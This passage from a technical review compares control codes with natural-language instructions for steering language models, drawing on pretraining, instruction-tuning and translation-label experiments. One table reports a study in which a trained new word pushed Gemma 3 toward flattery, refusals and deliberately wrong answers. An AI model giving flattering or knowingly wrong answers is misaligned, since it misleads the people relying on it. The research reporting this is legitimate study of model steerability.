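Hewitt and colleagues found that even cruder changes work to some extent. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on poems and their titles answered ordinary questions in prose and won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. But when fine-tuned on chess games, the model replied to almost everything with chess moves. The researchers also adjusted the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules, without any training. The rules made an answer more likely to end as it grew longer, penalized repeated tokens, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, including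 "I" and "should". The base model with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons.

The base model may already have had a form of instruction tuning, because developers now often include instructions and answers in pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they repeated the answers-only experiment with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included such data, and got nearly the same result (43.7%).

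These experiments are strong evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to give a passable answer to a plain request. They are weaker evidence that it supplies what a model needs to follow instructions exactly, because every comparison was with a model tuned on only about a thousand examples, and the judge compared the general quality of answers without checking specific constraints.

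Instruction-tuned models also still use what are in effect control codes. Hewitt and colleagues placed special markers before the user's words and before the model's answer, as chat systems usually do. The markers' names hardly mattered, since the answers-only model still won 41.8% of the time when the researchers replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B.

### How well current models obey

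Recent models score almost perfectly on IFEval, an older benchmark of simple constraints such as including a keyword, but they still fail many harder tests. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models conversations in which the user states one to three format constraints along the way, then used a program to check whether the final answer satisfied them all. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 48.4% of conversations, and the average was 25.1%. Every task was solvable, because the researchers kept only those that a strong model had solved within eight attempts.

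The result depends heavily on what the user asks for. Models satisfied only 37.5% of the individual format constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text. In a second set of conversations, they satisfied 90.6% of requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a given scope, though other language models did most of the judging. Some of the gap is due to the choice of constraints, since the format rules came from a benchmark designed to go beyond the familiar rules in IFEval. Letting a model reason before answering also made a large difference. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%.

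Small error rates add up when a request has many parts. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time and found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability $q$, it satisfies all $k$ of them with probability about $q^k$. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time would therefore satisfy seven at once only about 48% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

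Newer models do much better when each constraint applies to a named part of the text. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents and gave partial credit for each constraint satisfied. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 when they were given an outline and separate constraints for each section. They scored 0.66 and 0.65 when there was no outline and the constraints applied to the whole document, although these tasks had far fewer constraints. The open model Kimi K3 did best on the tasks without an outline, scoring 0.84.

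Models now find prohibitions, which they struggled with in COGNAC, easier to follow if the user lists the exact words to avoid. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two small models play Taboo in Italian, a game where a player describes a word without using five related words. Without an instruction to avoid those words, only 25% to 34% of descriptions complied. With the instruction, Gemma 3, which has 4 billion weights, complied 91.2% of the time. The larger gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it did not. This task is easier than COGNAC's because the model is given all five forbidden words, whereas a ban on "any politician" covers thousands of names that the model has to work out for itself.

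A model can fail to avoid even a single forbidden word, for example when a user asks for the capital of France and adds that the answer must not contain "Paris". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined 2,500 prompts that each forbade one word. When models complied, the instruction lowered the probability of the word. When they failed, it lowered the probability much less or not at all, and sometimes raised it. A prohibition has to name what it forbids, so the forbidden word becomes part of the text that the model continues.

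## Which works better when the two are compared directly?

CTRL, GPT-3 and FLAN differ in size, training data and purpose, so comparing their scores can't show whether codes or instructions steer better. A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same texts, one with codes and the other with instructions, and change nothing else. Four experiments from 2021 to 2023 come close to this. For requests that the model was trained on, the form made little difference. For new requests, natural language worked clearly better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the experiments usually changed something besides the form.

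### Known requests

In the GPT-2 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, control codes and English commands were about equally accurate on news topics and on the sentiment of Yelp reviews, but they differed more on length. The researchers sorted the news stories into three length ranges and the reviews into five, then checked whether each output fell in the requested range. Commands succeeded more often than codes on news (67.7% vs. 55.9%), while codes succeeded more often on Yelp reviews (94.9% vs. 91.9%).

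Two of the news scores for codes appear inconsistent, which suggests caution about small gaps. Codes scored 57.4% on topic and length together but only 55.9% on length alone, even though any story that meets both requirements also meets the length requirement. Either the two scores come from different batches of stories or one of them is wrong.

The same researchers also compared fixed categories with commands in FUDGE, a method that leaves the writing model as it is and adds a classifier. For each candidate next token, the classifier estimates how likely the finished text is to have the requested attribute $a$, and the program multiplies this estimate by the writing model's own probability:

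$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\, p(a \mid x_{\le i}).$$

The original FUDGE classifier picks one option from a full list, such as one of five levels of sentiment. Open-ended commands have no such list, so Zhang and colleagues had their language version answer the easier question of whether the text fits the command. They then built another version that kept the fixed categories but answered yes or no for each one.

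| What the classifier judges | News topic | News topic and length | Yelp sentiment | Yelp sentiment and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fixed category fits | 96.3% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 56.4% |
| Whether one fixed category fits | 98.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| Whether an English command fits | 96.5% | 91.4% | 77.5% | 64.0% |

Fixed categories beat commands by almost 10 points on Yelp sentiment when both use the yes-or-no question. Without the middle row, commands would seem to lead by more than 15 points, a gain that probably came from the question. Few comparisons of codes and instructions include a control like the middle row, and a seemingly incidental change can easily have a larger effect than the wording.

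The figures so far also flatter commands, because the test commands came from the same grammar as the training commands. With Zhang and colleagues' twenty hand-written phrasings, which were new to the model, the results for the GPT-2 prefix models looked quite different:

| Both attributes correct | Code | Command from the training grammar | Command in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic and length | 57.4% | 61.2% | 50.5% |
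| Yelp sentiment and length | 59.0% | 54.7% | 25.0% |

A code has only one spelling, so it avoids this loss. Accuracy on news topics stayed at 93.3% under the new phrasings, probably because a word like "sports" is easy to recognize, while the difference between "negative" and "very negative" depends more on the exact words. But a user who wanted a listed combination of sentiment and length from this model would have done far better with codes. The loss should be smaller in models trained on more requests. Users can also reduce it by including worked examples in the prompt, which Wei and colleagues found made FLAN's scores vary less between phrasings.

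With a larger model, instructions did slightly better than control codes on known requests. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights. They took ordinary sentences, mostly from the web, and used simple programs and classifiers to find which constraints each one satisfied. For example, a tokenizer counted its words and a classifier labeled its sentiment. For each of five kinds of constraint, they collected a million pairs of a sentence and a constraint it satisfied.

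In the main version of the experiment, the researchers turned each constraint into an instruction and put it before the sentence. For example, "The sentiment is positive" became "Write something positive." In a control version, they skipped this step. The grammar scores below measure how closely the output matched the requested structure, and the other scores measure how often it met the constraint.

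| Constraint | With an instruction | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seen in training* | | | |
| Keywords | 97.5 | 95.5 | 2.0 |
| Grammar | 88.3 | 85.0 | 3.3 |
| Topic and sentiment | 88.2 | 85.5 | 2.7 |
| Style | 90.6 | 88.4 | 2.2 |
| Length | 100.0 | 95.3 | 4.7 |
| *Unseen in training* | | | |
| Political slant | 83.4 | 67.7 | 15.7 |
| Humor and politeness | 87.3 | 65.1 | 22.2 |

On the seen constraints, the version without instructions scored 2 to 5 points lower. It still roughly matched models that the researchers had fine-tuned separately for each kind of constraint, except on length. Its text was also a little less fluent, with perplexity 2.2 to 3.7 points higher.

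Some of the instructions were barely natural language. A grammar instruction asked in English for "a part-of-speech sequence" and then listed it in codes such as "NOUN VERB DET NOUN". It is hard to see how anyone could write the same request concisely in ordinary words.

Natural-language wording also added little when models were trained on answer quality. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, fine-tuned base models such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, on pairs of answers that people had compared. Each training sequence contained a question, a worse answer and a better answer, with feedback before each answer. The model was trained to predict the answers but not the feedback.

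One version of the model was trained on only two feedback labels, "Good" and "Bad". The full version was also trained on worded feedback, such as "a good summary is" or "you are an unhelpful assistant". Seventy-five hired raters compared the two versions' summaries of Reddit posts and called 74.3% of comparisons a tie. They preferred the full version in 15.1% and the two-label version in 10.6%. The running text of the paper gives 14.1% and 11.6% instead, which leaves the same share of ties.

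That discrepancy matters because the effect is so small. The full version won 59% of the comparisons that had a winner according to the first set of figures, and 55% according to the second. If the judgments were independent, a result significant at the 5% level would require about 490 comparisons in total under the first set and about 1,600 under the second.

The two labels supplied most of the method's benefit. The full version beat a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train on people's preferences, by 45.3% to 30.8%, and the version with labels beat it by 42.4% to 32.1%. The full version also beat a model trained with a feedback label before a single answer, by 42.3% to 29.6%. Worded feedback added little, so most of its lead over that model probably came from training on a worse and a better answer side by side.

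There are two further reasons not to treat this experiment as a direct comparison of codes and instructions. "Good" and "Bad" are English words whose meaning GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning. Also, Liu and colleagues steered their models with simple positive labels like "Good" at the time of use, even when training had included the longer phrases. The experiment therefore tests whether feedback written as phrases helps in training, but not whether a sentence works better than a label as a request.

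### Unseen requests

An arbitrary code almost always fails for a new topic, because only training can give the code a meaning. So when Zhang and colleagues withheld a news topic from training, they could compare commands (22.2%) only with a model that received no request (0.9%).

The 0.9% is so low because fine-tuning on the other three topics had taught the model to write about those, and the command sometimes only partly overcame this training. For example, when the researchers withheld world news from fine-tuning and then requested it, the model wrote sports stories that mentioned several countries.

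The extra news collections doubled compliance to 44.8%, but they would not have helped a model with codes in the same way. It could have trained on the same stories, with a code for each new topic, and still have had no code for the withheld one. The extra stories also raised the output's perplexity from 14.8 to 17.6, suggesting less fluent text. Part of this increase may be an artifact, because the researchers had fine-tuned the scoring model on the original news collection, and it would give higher perplexity to stories in another outlet's style even if they were well written.

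An English command was not enough by itself. FUDGE, given the same kind of command, produced the withheld topic only 3.8% of the time, or 7.1% with the extra news collections. Its writing model had not been fine-tuned on any stories about that topic. When Zhang and colleagues added those stories to the writing model's data, without labels, FUDGE's success rose to 20.3% and 41.6%, respectively, probably because the classifier can only promote words that are already plausible under the writing model. The same change barely affected the scores of the version with the command as a prefix (20.4% and 45.5%).

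The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is more informative about unseen requests, because it includes a version of the model without instructions. They kept political slant, humor and politeness out of training. Removing the instructions lowered scores by 15.7 points on political slant and 22.2 points on humor and politeness, compared with 2 to 5 points on constraints seen in training. With instructions, the model came within about a point of models trained on the held-out constraints, which scored 84.7 and 88.1.

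The prompts for unseen constraints also included a few example texts that satisfied the constraint. The examples helped, but the instruction seems to have helped more. With instructions and no examples, the model scored 79.8 and 83.1, well above the version that lacked instructions. In a separate test, the researchers left length out of training. Their model then met a length request 82% of the time from the description alone and 88% with five examples, compared with 65% for the original T0. They did not run this test with codes.

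Three features of this experiment make the gap hard to interpret:

- T0 had already gone through instruction tuning before Zhou and colleagues began. A request like "Write something positive" matched a format it knew well, so the version with instructions started with an advantage that a base model would not have had.
- Zhou and colleagues don't describe what the model read in the version without instructions. If it read something like "the sentiment is positive", both sides used English, and the experiment compared a description of the text with a request for it.
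- They give no score for an uncontrolled model on political slant, humor or politeness. Some of the 65 to 68 points may be what the model would have scored by chance.

FLAN avoids the first problem, since Wei and colleagues started from a base model. Its pretraining data consisted of web documents, some of them containing computer code, along with dialogue and Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on the same collection of tasks in three ways, which they illustrated with an exercise in translating "The dog runs." into French:

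| Fine-tuning | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." |
| Dataset name | [Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs. |
| No template | The dog runs. |

They then tested each model on four types of task that were absent from its fine-tuning: translation, reading comprehension, answering questions from memory, and judging whether one statement follows from another. Both alternatives did substantially worse than instructions.

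All three models were fine-tuned on the same tasks, so fine-tuning on many tasks probably doesn't account for all of FLAN's gains alone. The experiment is also better evidence against codes than a test with arbitrary tokens would be, because a bracketed name like the one above contains words, such as "Translation" and "French", that a model could have used if it knew what they meant.

Wei and colleagues had to give ordinary instructions at test time to the model trained without a template, because otherwise the prompt would not have specified the task. The model had never seen such instructions in fine-tuning, so its poor score could reflect that mismatch. They tested the model trained on dataset names with both instructions and names. Even with names, which matched its training format, it fell well short of FLAN. This is the strongest result in favor of natural language in the four experiments.

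Even so, an instruction usually contains more information than a name. The name "RTE" doesn't explain that the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, while an instruction for the same dataset describes the task and the kind of answer to give. A person who had never worked with these datasets would also do better with the instruction. The result therefore supports instructions over dataset names, but it doesn't show whether a longer, more explicit label would have worked as well.

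Model size is another limit, since instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen types of task. Wei and colleagues ran that test only with instructions, so it's unclear whether dataset names would have been more or less harmful. Small models can still benefit when the request is closer to their training. Commands helped GPT-2 small, which is far below that size, reach a withheld topic, but it had already been trained to write news stories on request and only the topic was new. FLAN was tested on a type of task it had never been trained to do.

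### New combinations of known requests

A request can also be new because it combines two familiar parts that never appeared together in training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues left length out of every training command for one topic at a time. The version with the command as a prefix lost about two points on news and one on Yelp. FUDGE received the same English commands, and its score fell from 91.4% to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on Yelp. Its news stories also became barely readable, with a perplexity of 57.3.

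So writing a request in English doesn't guarantee that a model can combine the request's parts. How the model uses the request matters at least as much as whether it is in English. Zhang and colleagues didn't include codes in this test, but codes might have worked well too, since the beer-review network and Google's translation model both used them to handle new combinations.

### Familiar words or full sentences?

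The four experiments used quite different kinds of code. Zhang and colleagues used a token with no prior meaning, Wei and colleagues used a bracketed name with some readable words, and Liu and colleagues used a common English adjective. The form of the code used by Zhou and colleagues is unknown. An instruction differs from an arbitrary token in at least two ways, because it contains familiar words and arranges them in a sentence. Either difference could explain why instructions had the advantage on unseen requests.

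A developer could withhold business news from training and then try three prefixes: a new token, the single word "business", and "Please write a business story". Comparing the token with the word would measure the effect of using a familiar word, and comparing the word with the sentence would measure the effect of the phrasing. Zhang and colleagues tested only full-sentence instructions on withheld topics, so a label reading "Topic: business" could have worked just as well, provided the model had trained on similar labels for other topics. Such a model would still count as using control codes, but users could add a code by typing another word.

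The FLAN experiment comes closest to testing this, and its readable labels did worse than sentences. But the labels were also less informative, and each dataset had only one, while Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates per dataset. Variety can help a model learn to interpret requests in general instead of memorizing strings. When Zhang and colleagues tested FUDGE on newly worded commands for Yelp, it got both attributes right 46.2% of the time after training on their varied grammar, but only 14.8% after training on twenty fixed patterns. Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit. Using one template per constraint instead of several lowered performance on unseen constraints by less than a point, perhaps because T0 had already been trained on many kinds of instruction. None of these experiments gave the codes similar variety by training on several labels with the same meaning.

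There is therefore good evidence that natural language extends what a model can be asked to do, but only weak evidence on whether this requires full sentences. The comparisons don't test the third claim, about training data, because each kept the pretraining data fixed and so can't show whether a model pretrained on different text would work better with a different kind of prompt.

| Experiment | Code or control | Natural language | Known requests | Unseen requests | Main confounds |
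|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | New token for each attribute | Varied English commands | News topic: 90.7% for codes, 93.3% for language. Yelp sentiment: 64.4% and 63.7% | Withheld topic: 22.2% for language, 44.8% with extra data, 0.9% with no control | Codes can't name the withheld topic; no codes in the test of new combinations |
| Zhou and colleagues, T0 | Constraint not turned into an instruction | Instruction | Language ahead by 2.0 to 4.7 points | Language ahead by 15.7 and 22.2 points | T0 already instruction-tuned; form of the control unclear |
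| Wei and colleagues, 137-billion-weight base model | Dataset name, or no template | Ten templates per dataset | Not compared | Language substantially ahead | Instructions more informative and more varied |
| Liu and colleagues, models such as GPT-J | "Good" and "Bad" | Worded feedback as well | Language preferred by 15.1% to 10.6%, with 74.3% ties | Not compared | Labels are English words; both versions used simple labels after training |

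## Why would training on prose favour natural language?

In the direct comparisons, natural language did better than codes on new requests. The usual explanation starts from pretraining and has four steps:

1. Training teaches a model what tends to follow the contexts in its data, so a prompt works best when it resembles contexts the model has seen.
2. Ordinary words occur in a vast number of contexts, often just before the thing they describe. A page that promises a recipe usually goes on to give one.
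3. A newly invented code has occurred in no context at all, so its embedding carries no information about what should follow.
4. Words can combine into requests that nobody has made before. A user can ask for a sonnet about tax law even if the training data contained no such poem, because it contained sonnets and it contained tax law.

This argument implies only that natural language works better than control codes the model wasn't trained on. It leaves open how natural language compares with trained codes. The argument also applies to text that isn't a full sentence, such as "TL;DR:", whose meaning GPT-2 learned from ordinary web pages.

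### How well the steps hold up

Some web pages pair a request with a response that fulfils it. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) suggests that models may learn from Stack Exchange how instructions relate to answers. Developers often include this group of question-and-answer websites in pretraining data.

A phrase steers a model if it comes before one kind of text much more often than before others. The quantity of prose therefore matters less than the argument suggests. "The" is one of the most common words in English, but putting it before a text barely steers the model. "Translate into French" can come before a French translation, but it can also appear in a school exercise, a software menu or a complaint about a bad translation, where no French need follow.

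Good direct evidence indicates that a token has no learned meaning for a model if it never occurred in training. A model's vocabulary can include such tokens because developers often build the vocabulary from a different dataset. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched for them in two dozen models and found that they typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. One example from GPT-2 is "TheNitrome", a fragment of a username. In models with separate input and output embeddings, prediction errors never adjust the input embedding of a token that is missing from the training text, so it stays at its starting value or shrinks toward zero.

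A token whose embedding carries no information can still make a model hallucinate or write garbled text. An invented code may therefore work worse than no code at all.

The ability to form new combinations distinguishes words from codes less clearly, because Keskar and colleagues could recombine CTRL's codes too. Words have the advantage mainly because there are enough of them to describe almost anything a user might want. Familiar words still don't guarantee success, since GPT-2 often failed on withheld news topics.

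### The argument in terms of probability

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) puts this kind of reasoning into mathematical form to explain how GPT-3 can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish".

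Their explanation is that each training document has a hidden concept that determines what kind of information follows what. In a short biography, for instance, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer the concept from the part it has read, and it infers the concept behind a prompt in the same way.

Write $s$ for the hidden task, $c$ for the prefix and $x$ for the text that follows. The probability of the text is then a sum over all the tasks the model might be facing:

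$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{s} p(x \mid s, c)\, p(s \mid c).$$

The factor $p(x \mid s, c)$ is the probability of the model's output for a given task and prefix. It depends on the prefix as well as the task because the prefix may contain material to work on, such as a sentence to translate. The factor $p(s \mid c)$ is the probability of each task given the prefix. A code or instruction that only identifies the task can help only by changing $p(s \mid c)$.

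Bayes' rule determines the size of that shift. In terms of odds, with $\bar{s}$ standing for every task other than $s$,

$$\frac{p(s \mid c)}{p(\bar{s} \mid c)} = \frac{p(c \mid s)}{p(c \mid \bar{s})} \times \frac{p(s)}{p(\bar{s})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the prefix is to appear before this kind of text than before any other text. The second is the prior odds, which reflect how common the task is. A phrase's overall frequency isn't in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because a phrase must occur often enough in the training data for a model to learn its ratio.

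Suppose, to take an invented example, that translation has a prior of 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. A phrase that is 500 times likelier before translations than elsewhere raises the odds to 500 to 99, or about 83%. An unknown code is equally likely everywhere, which gives it a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 1%. Now suppose that a developer has trained a code until its ratio is 10,000, and that each worked example in the prompt has a ratio of 20. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply:

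| Prefix (invented figures) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of translation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown code | 1 | 1% |
| Ordinary phrase | 500 | 83% |
| Trained code | 10,000 | 99% |
| Unknown code and three examples | 8,000 | 99% |
| Ordinary phrase and one example | 10,000 | 99% |

The prior makes a large difference. For a rarer task with a prior of 0.01%, the same phrase raises the probability to about 5%, and the trained code raises it to 50%. With a prior of 25%, both raise it to more than 99%. This may help explain why codes and commands had such similar results on known news topics. A model fine-tuned on four equally common topics would start with a prior of about 25% for each, so even a moderately clear prefix would be enough to identify the topic.

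### Why a trained code can be sharper than a sentence

A phrase's likelihood ratio depends on every use of it in the training data, whatever the writer's purpose. A developer can put a code before only one kind of text, so the code's ratio depends mostly on how accurately the developer labels the data. By the same reasoning that favors words over an untrained code, a well-trained code should work better than words.

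Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found some support for this with Gemma 3, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, on 2,100 answers that shared a trait such as flattery or brevity. They then put the word into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer." For comparison, they replaced the word with Gemma's own description of its meaning, and with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

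Each score below shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behavior and the training answers a prefix closed. A score can exceed 100% if the prefix overshoots.

| Trait | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
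| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven traits | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new word's lead over the description comes mostly from one trait, the frequent use of "like", and the description scored higher on three of the seven traits. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to natural language, because Gemma had to infer the descriptions from the embedding. A person who knew the intended trait could probably have written better ones. But the new word did much better than any single synonym, so a trained code can express something for which English has no equally short term.

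A learned prefix can do things that no sequence of ordinary tokens of the same length can. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. They then looked for a six-item prefix that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

A prefix of ordinary tokens can contain only heads and tails. After one head in six flips, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of $(1+1)/(6+2) = 25\%$, and no number of heads in six flips gives exactly 20%. Six flips also leave the bias uncertain, so the estimate keeps changing as more flips come in. When Genewein and colleagues instead trained six embeddings that matched no token, the network's predictions for this coin became optimal. Training can likewise give a control code an embedding that no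 existing word has.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula fits the first three steps of the argument well, but it doesn't easily explain new combinations of words. A model that chooses among the tasks in its training data can't choose one that wasn't there. Xie and colleagues showed this with models trained on artificial text from five hidden concepts, each with its own probabilities for which token follows which. The models became more accurate with more and longer examples in the prompt, but not when the examples came from five concepts absent from the training data.

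The same experiment showed that variety in the data matters. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on only one concept, it gained nothing from examples in the prompt, presumably because training had never required it to infer which concept a text came from. A model trained on random sequences gained nothing either, even though the sequences contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens.

A sonnet about tax law is a new task if each task is a single item on a list, but not if a task combines a form and a subject that a model can infer separately. Xie and colleagues propose a similar split, of concepts into meaning and syntax, but didn't test it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't produce behavior substantially different from anything in pretraining, though they add that for the largest models it is hard to say what counts as substantially new.

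It is also unclear how closely real models follow Bayes' rule. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes several studies that extend the Bayesian account, including one in which transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors even on kinds of function absent from pretraining. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate a condition of Bayesian learning. If the order of examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift in a predictable direction as it adds examples drawn from its own predictions. Even in the artificial setting of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. The formula is therefore best used as a guide to which prompts should help, and no real model should be expected to match the exact percentages in the translation example.

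### Other explanations

Instruction tuning is an alternative explanation. Developers tune assistants on requests in natural language, so assistants might follow natural-language instructions only because of that tuning. If so, a model tuned on codes would follow codes.

Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that a model tuned only on answers still followed instructions, which is evidence against this explanation. An and colleagues got similar results with newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. But the answers-only models followed instructions less exactly. On requests with several parts, Llama 3.1 met 69% of the individual requirements after answers-only training, compared with 77% after ordinary instruction tuning. Base models are still unreliable at following instructions, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave its base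 models three worked examples instead of a bare instruction.

Tuning on English instructions can also help a model use prefixes that aren't English. Wei and colleagues trained prefixes of ten learned embeddings for both FLAN and its base model. The prefixes worked better with FLAN in every setting, often by more than 10%. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model better at carrying out tasks, however the user specifies them.

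The instructions in the FLAN comparison also contained more information than the dataset names. In the formula, any detail that rules out other tasks raises the likelihood ratio, whether or not it is in prose. A fair test would compare "Translate this sentence from English to French" with "task: translation; from: English; to: French". If the two did equally well, the apparent advantage of sentences would come from their detail. GPT-3 had similar translation scores with two plain labels and with a full sentence, which suggests this explanation, although the sentence also praised the translator's skill.

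Varied phrasing could also explain part of the advantage, because Zhang et al. and Wei et al. both trained on many phrasings of each instruction but only one form of each code.

Some evidence suggests that the meaning of a prompt matters less than people assume. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) describes training models with more than 30 templates to judge whether one statement follows from another. The models often learned just as fast from misleading or irrelevant templates as from good instructions. Misleading templates should have slowed the models down if they used the meaning of the templates to learn the task. But a model with training examples can learn to treat any fixed string as a code, so this result is weak evidence about how models handle requests they haven't been trained on.

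Convenience for users is a good reason for developers to build products around natural-language instructions, but it doesn't explain a higher success rate for those instructions in experiments where researchers prepare both them and the control codes.

### What the argument predicts

Several predictions follow from the argument from training data. Some of them also follow from other explanations, so confirming those would be weaker evidence for the argument.

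| Prediction | Do other explanations predict it too? |
|---|---|
| Codes that are common in the training data should work without special training | Mostly not, if the model is a base model and the code contains no more detail than a sentence |
| Rare wordings should do worse than common ones with the same meaning | Partly, since instruction tuning also uses mostly common wordings |
| A few examples should close the gap between codes and instructions | Yes, because examples add information |
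| More computer code in training should help code-like prompts | Mostly not, if instruction tuning stays the same |
| Codes placed in pretraining should catch up with natural language | Yes, if models simply obey whatever form they trained on |

The success of "TL;DR:" with GPT-2 fits the prediction about common codes, and instruction tuning can't explain it because GPT-2 had none.

The prediction about rare wordings has mixed support. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, 2022) searched the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta, for 108 prompts that asked for the topic of a news story. They found only nine word for word, so they used perplexity as a rough measure of how familiar each prompt was, with lower perplexity meaning more familiar. With the largest OPT model, more familiar news prompts tended to make the correct answer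 more probable (a correlation of −0.63 between perplexity and the answer's log probability). Most other tasks showed the same tendency, but for film reviews the correlation was 0.35, so less familiar prompts tended to do better.

For *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) wrote common-word and rare-word versions of math problems and kept only those that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in rare ones. This is evidence that wording matters, but the researchers reworded the problems themselves. Rare words might make a problem harder to understand without making the request for an answer less clear.

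The formula also gives a reason to expect exceptions, since an odd phrase that fits only the right task can identify it better than a familiar phrase that fits many. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a study of models that predict binary sequences, found that the best prompt can look atypical of its task, partly because of biases in the pretraining data. The prediction should therefore be about how well a wording separates one task from others, which is harder to measure than how common the wording is.

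Whether examples can make up for an unknown code or word seems to depend on the model. In the translation case, three examples were enough. In the new-word experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a word quite well when it was defined by ten examples in the prompt, but the much smaller Gemma 3 did far worse this way than it did with a trained embedding.

If training on prose makes sentences effective as instructions, a model trained on a lot of computer code should respond better to tags, brackets and key-value pairs than a similar model trained on little code. This prediction is more useful for testing the role of training data, because testing it requires changing the data and not just the prompt.

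*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sum over hidden variables to codes in pretraining, with a document's source in place of the task. Its hypothetical example is training data that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few Reddit-style sentences could pull it toward writing more of the same. A model that receives the source as an input throughout training doesn't have to infer it. Codes should then match or beat descriptions for anything the labels cover, but descriptions should keep their advantage for everything else.

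## Does the make-up of the training data explain which prompts work?

If a prompt works because of what usually follows its words in the training data, researchers should be able to predict which prompts will work by searching that data. Few can run such a search, because most developers keep their training data private. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They counted the labels that preceded translations in the data, then used the same labels as prompts.

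PaLM's training data contained 780 billion tokens, of which 50% were social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books, 5% computer code, 4% Wikipedia and 1% news. About 95% was therefore natural language. Because this mixture was the same for every prompt, the overall share of natural language can't explain why some one-word labels worked well and others failed almost completely, though finer details of the data might.

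### Translations that nobody put there on purpose

PaLM's developers hadn't deliberately included translations, so the researchers had to find the ones that occurred by accident. They split the data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one. A program then identified the language of each token and flagged any piece with long enough runs of both English and one of 44 other languages. It flagged 1.4% of the pieces.

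Text that contains two languages often doesn't contain a translation. In a sample of 100 English-French fragments, only 20 contained translations. Another 20 contained related content, such as a French passage and an English summary of it. Fifty-five contained neither, for example because an English article cited a French book or a web page contained two unrelated texts. The other five were errors.

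The researchers picked out the translations with a model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. They paired each sentence with its closest match in the other language and kept the pair if the match was close enough. This produced more than 30 million pairs, although only 0.34% of fragments contained one. The pairs seem to be of good quality. A French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same amount of standard translation data.

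Finally, the researchers looked for labels. For each language, they listed the most common strings that ended in a colon and came directly before a sentence in a pair, then checked the list by hand. Four kinds of label appeared in many languages. For French they were "French:", "FR:", "Français:" and "Traduction:", which is French for "translation". All four were rare, appearing about 4,300 times in total across all languages, because most of the translations followed no fixed layout.

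### Four labels, counted and tested

Briakou and colleagues then asked PaLM to translate from English into each language. The prompt consisted of a label for English, the sentence, and a label for the other language. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human translation, so a word with the wrong ending still earns some credit.

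The table groups the languages by how much text in each language PaLM was trained on. "Found" is the number of times a kind of label appeared before a translation in the training data.

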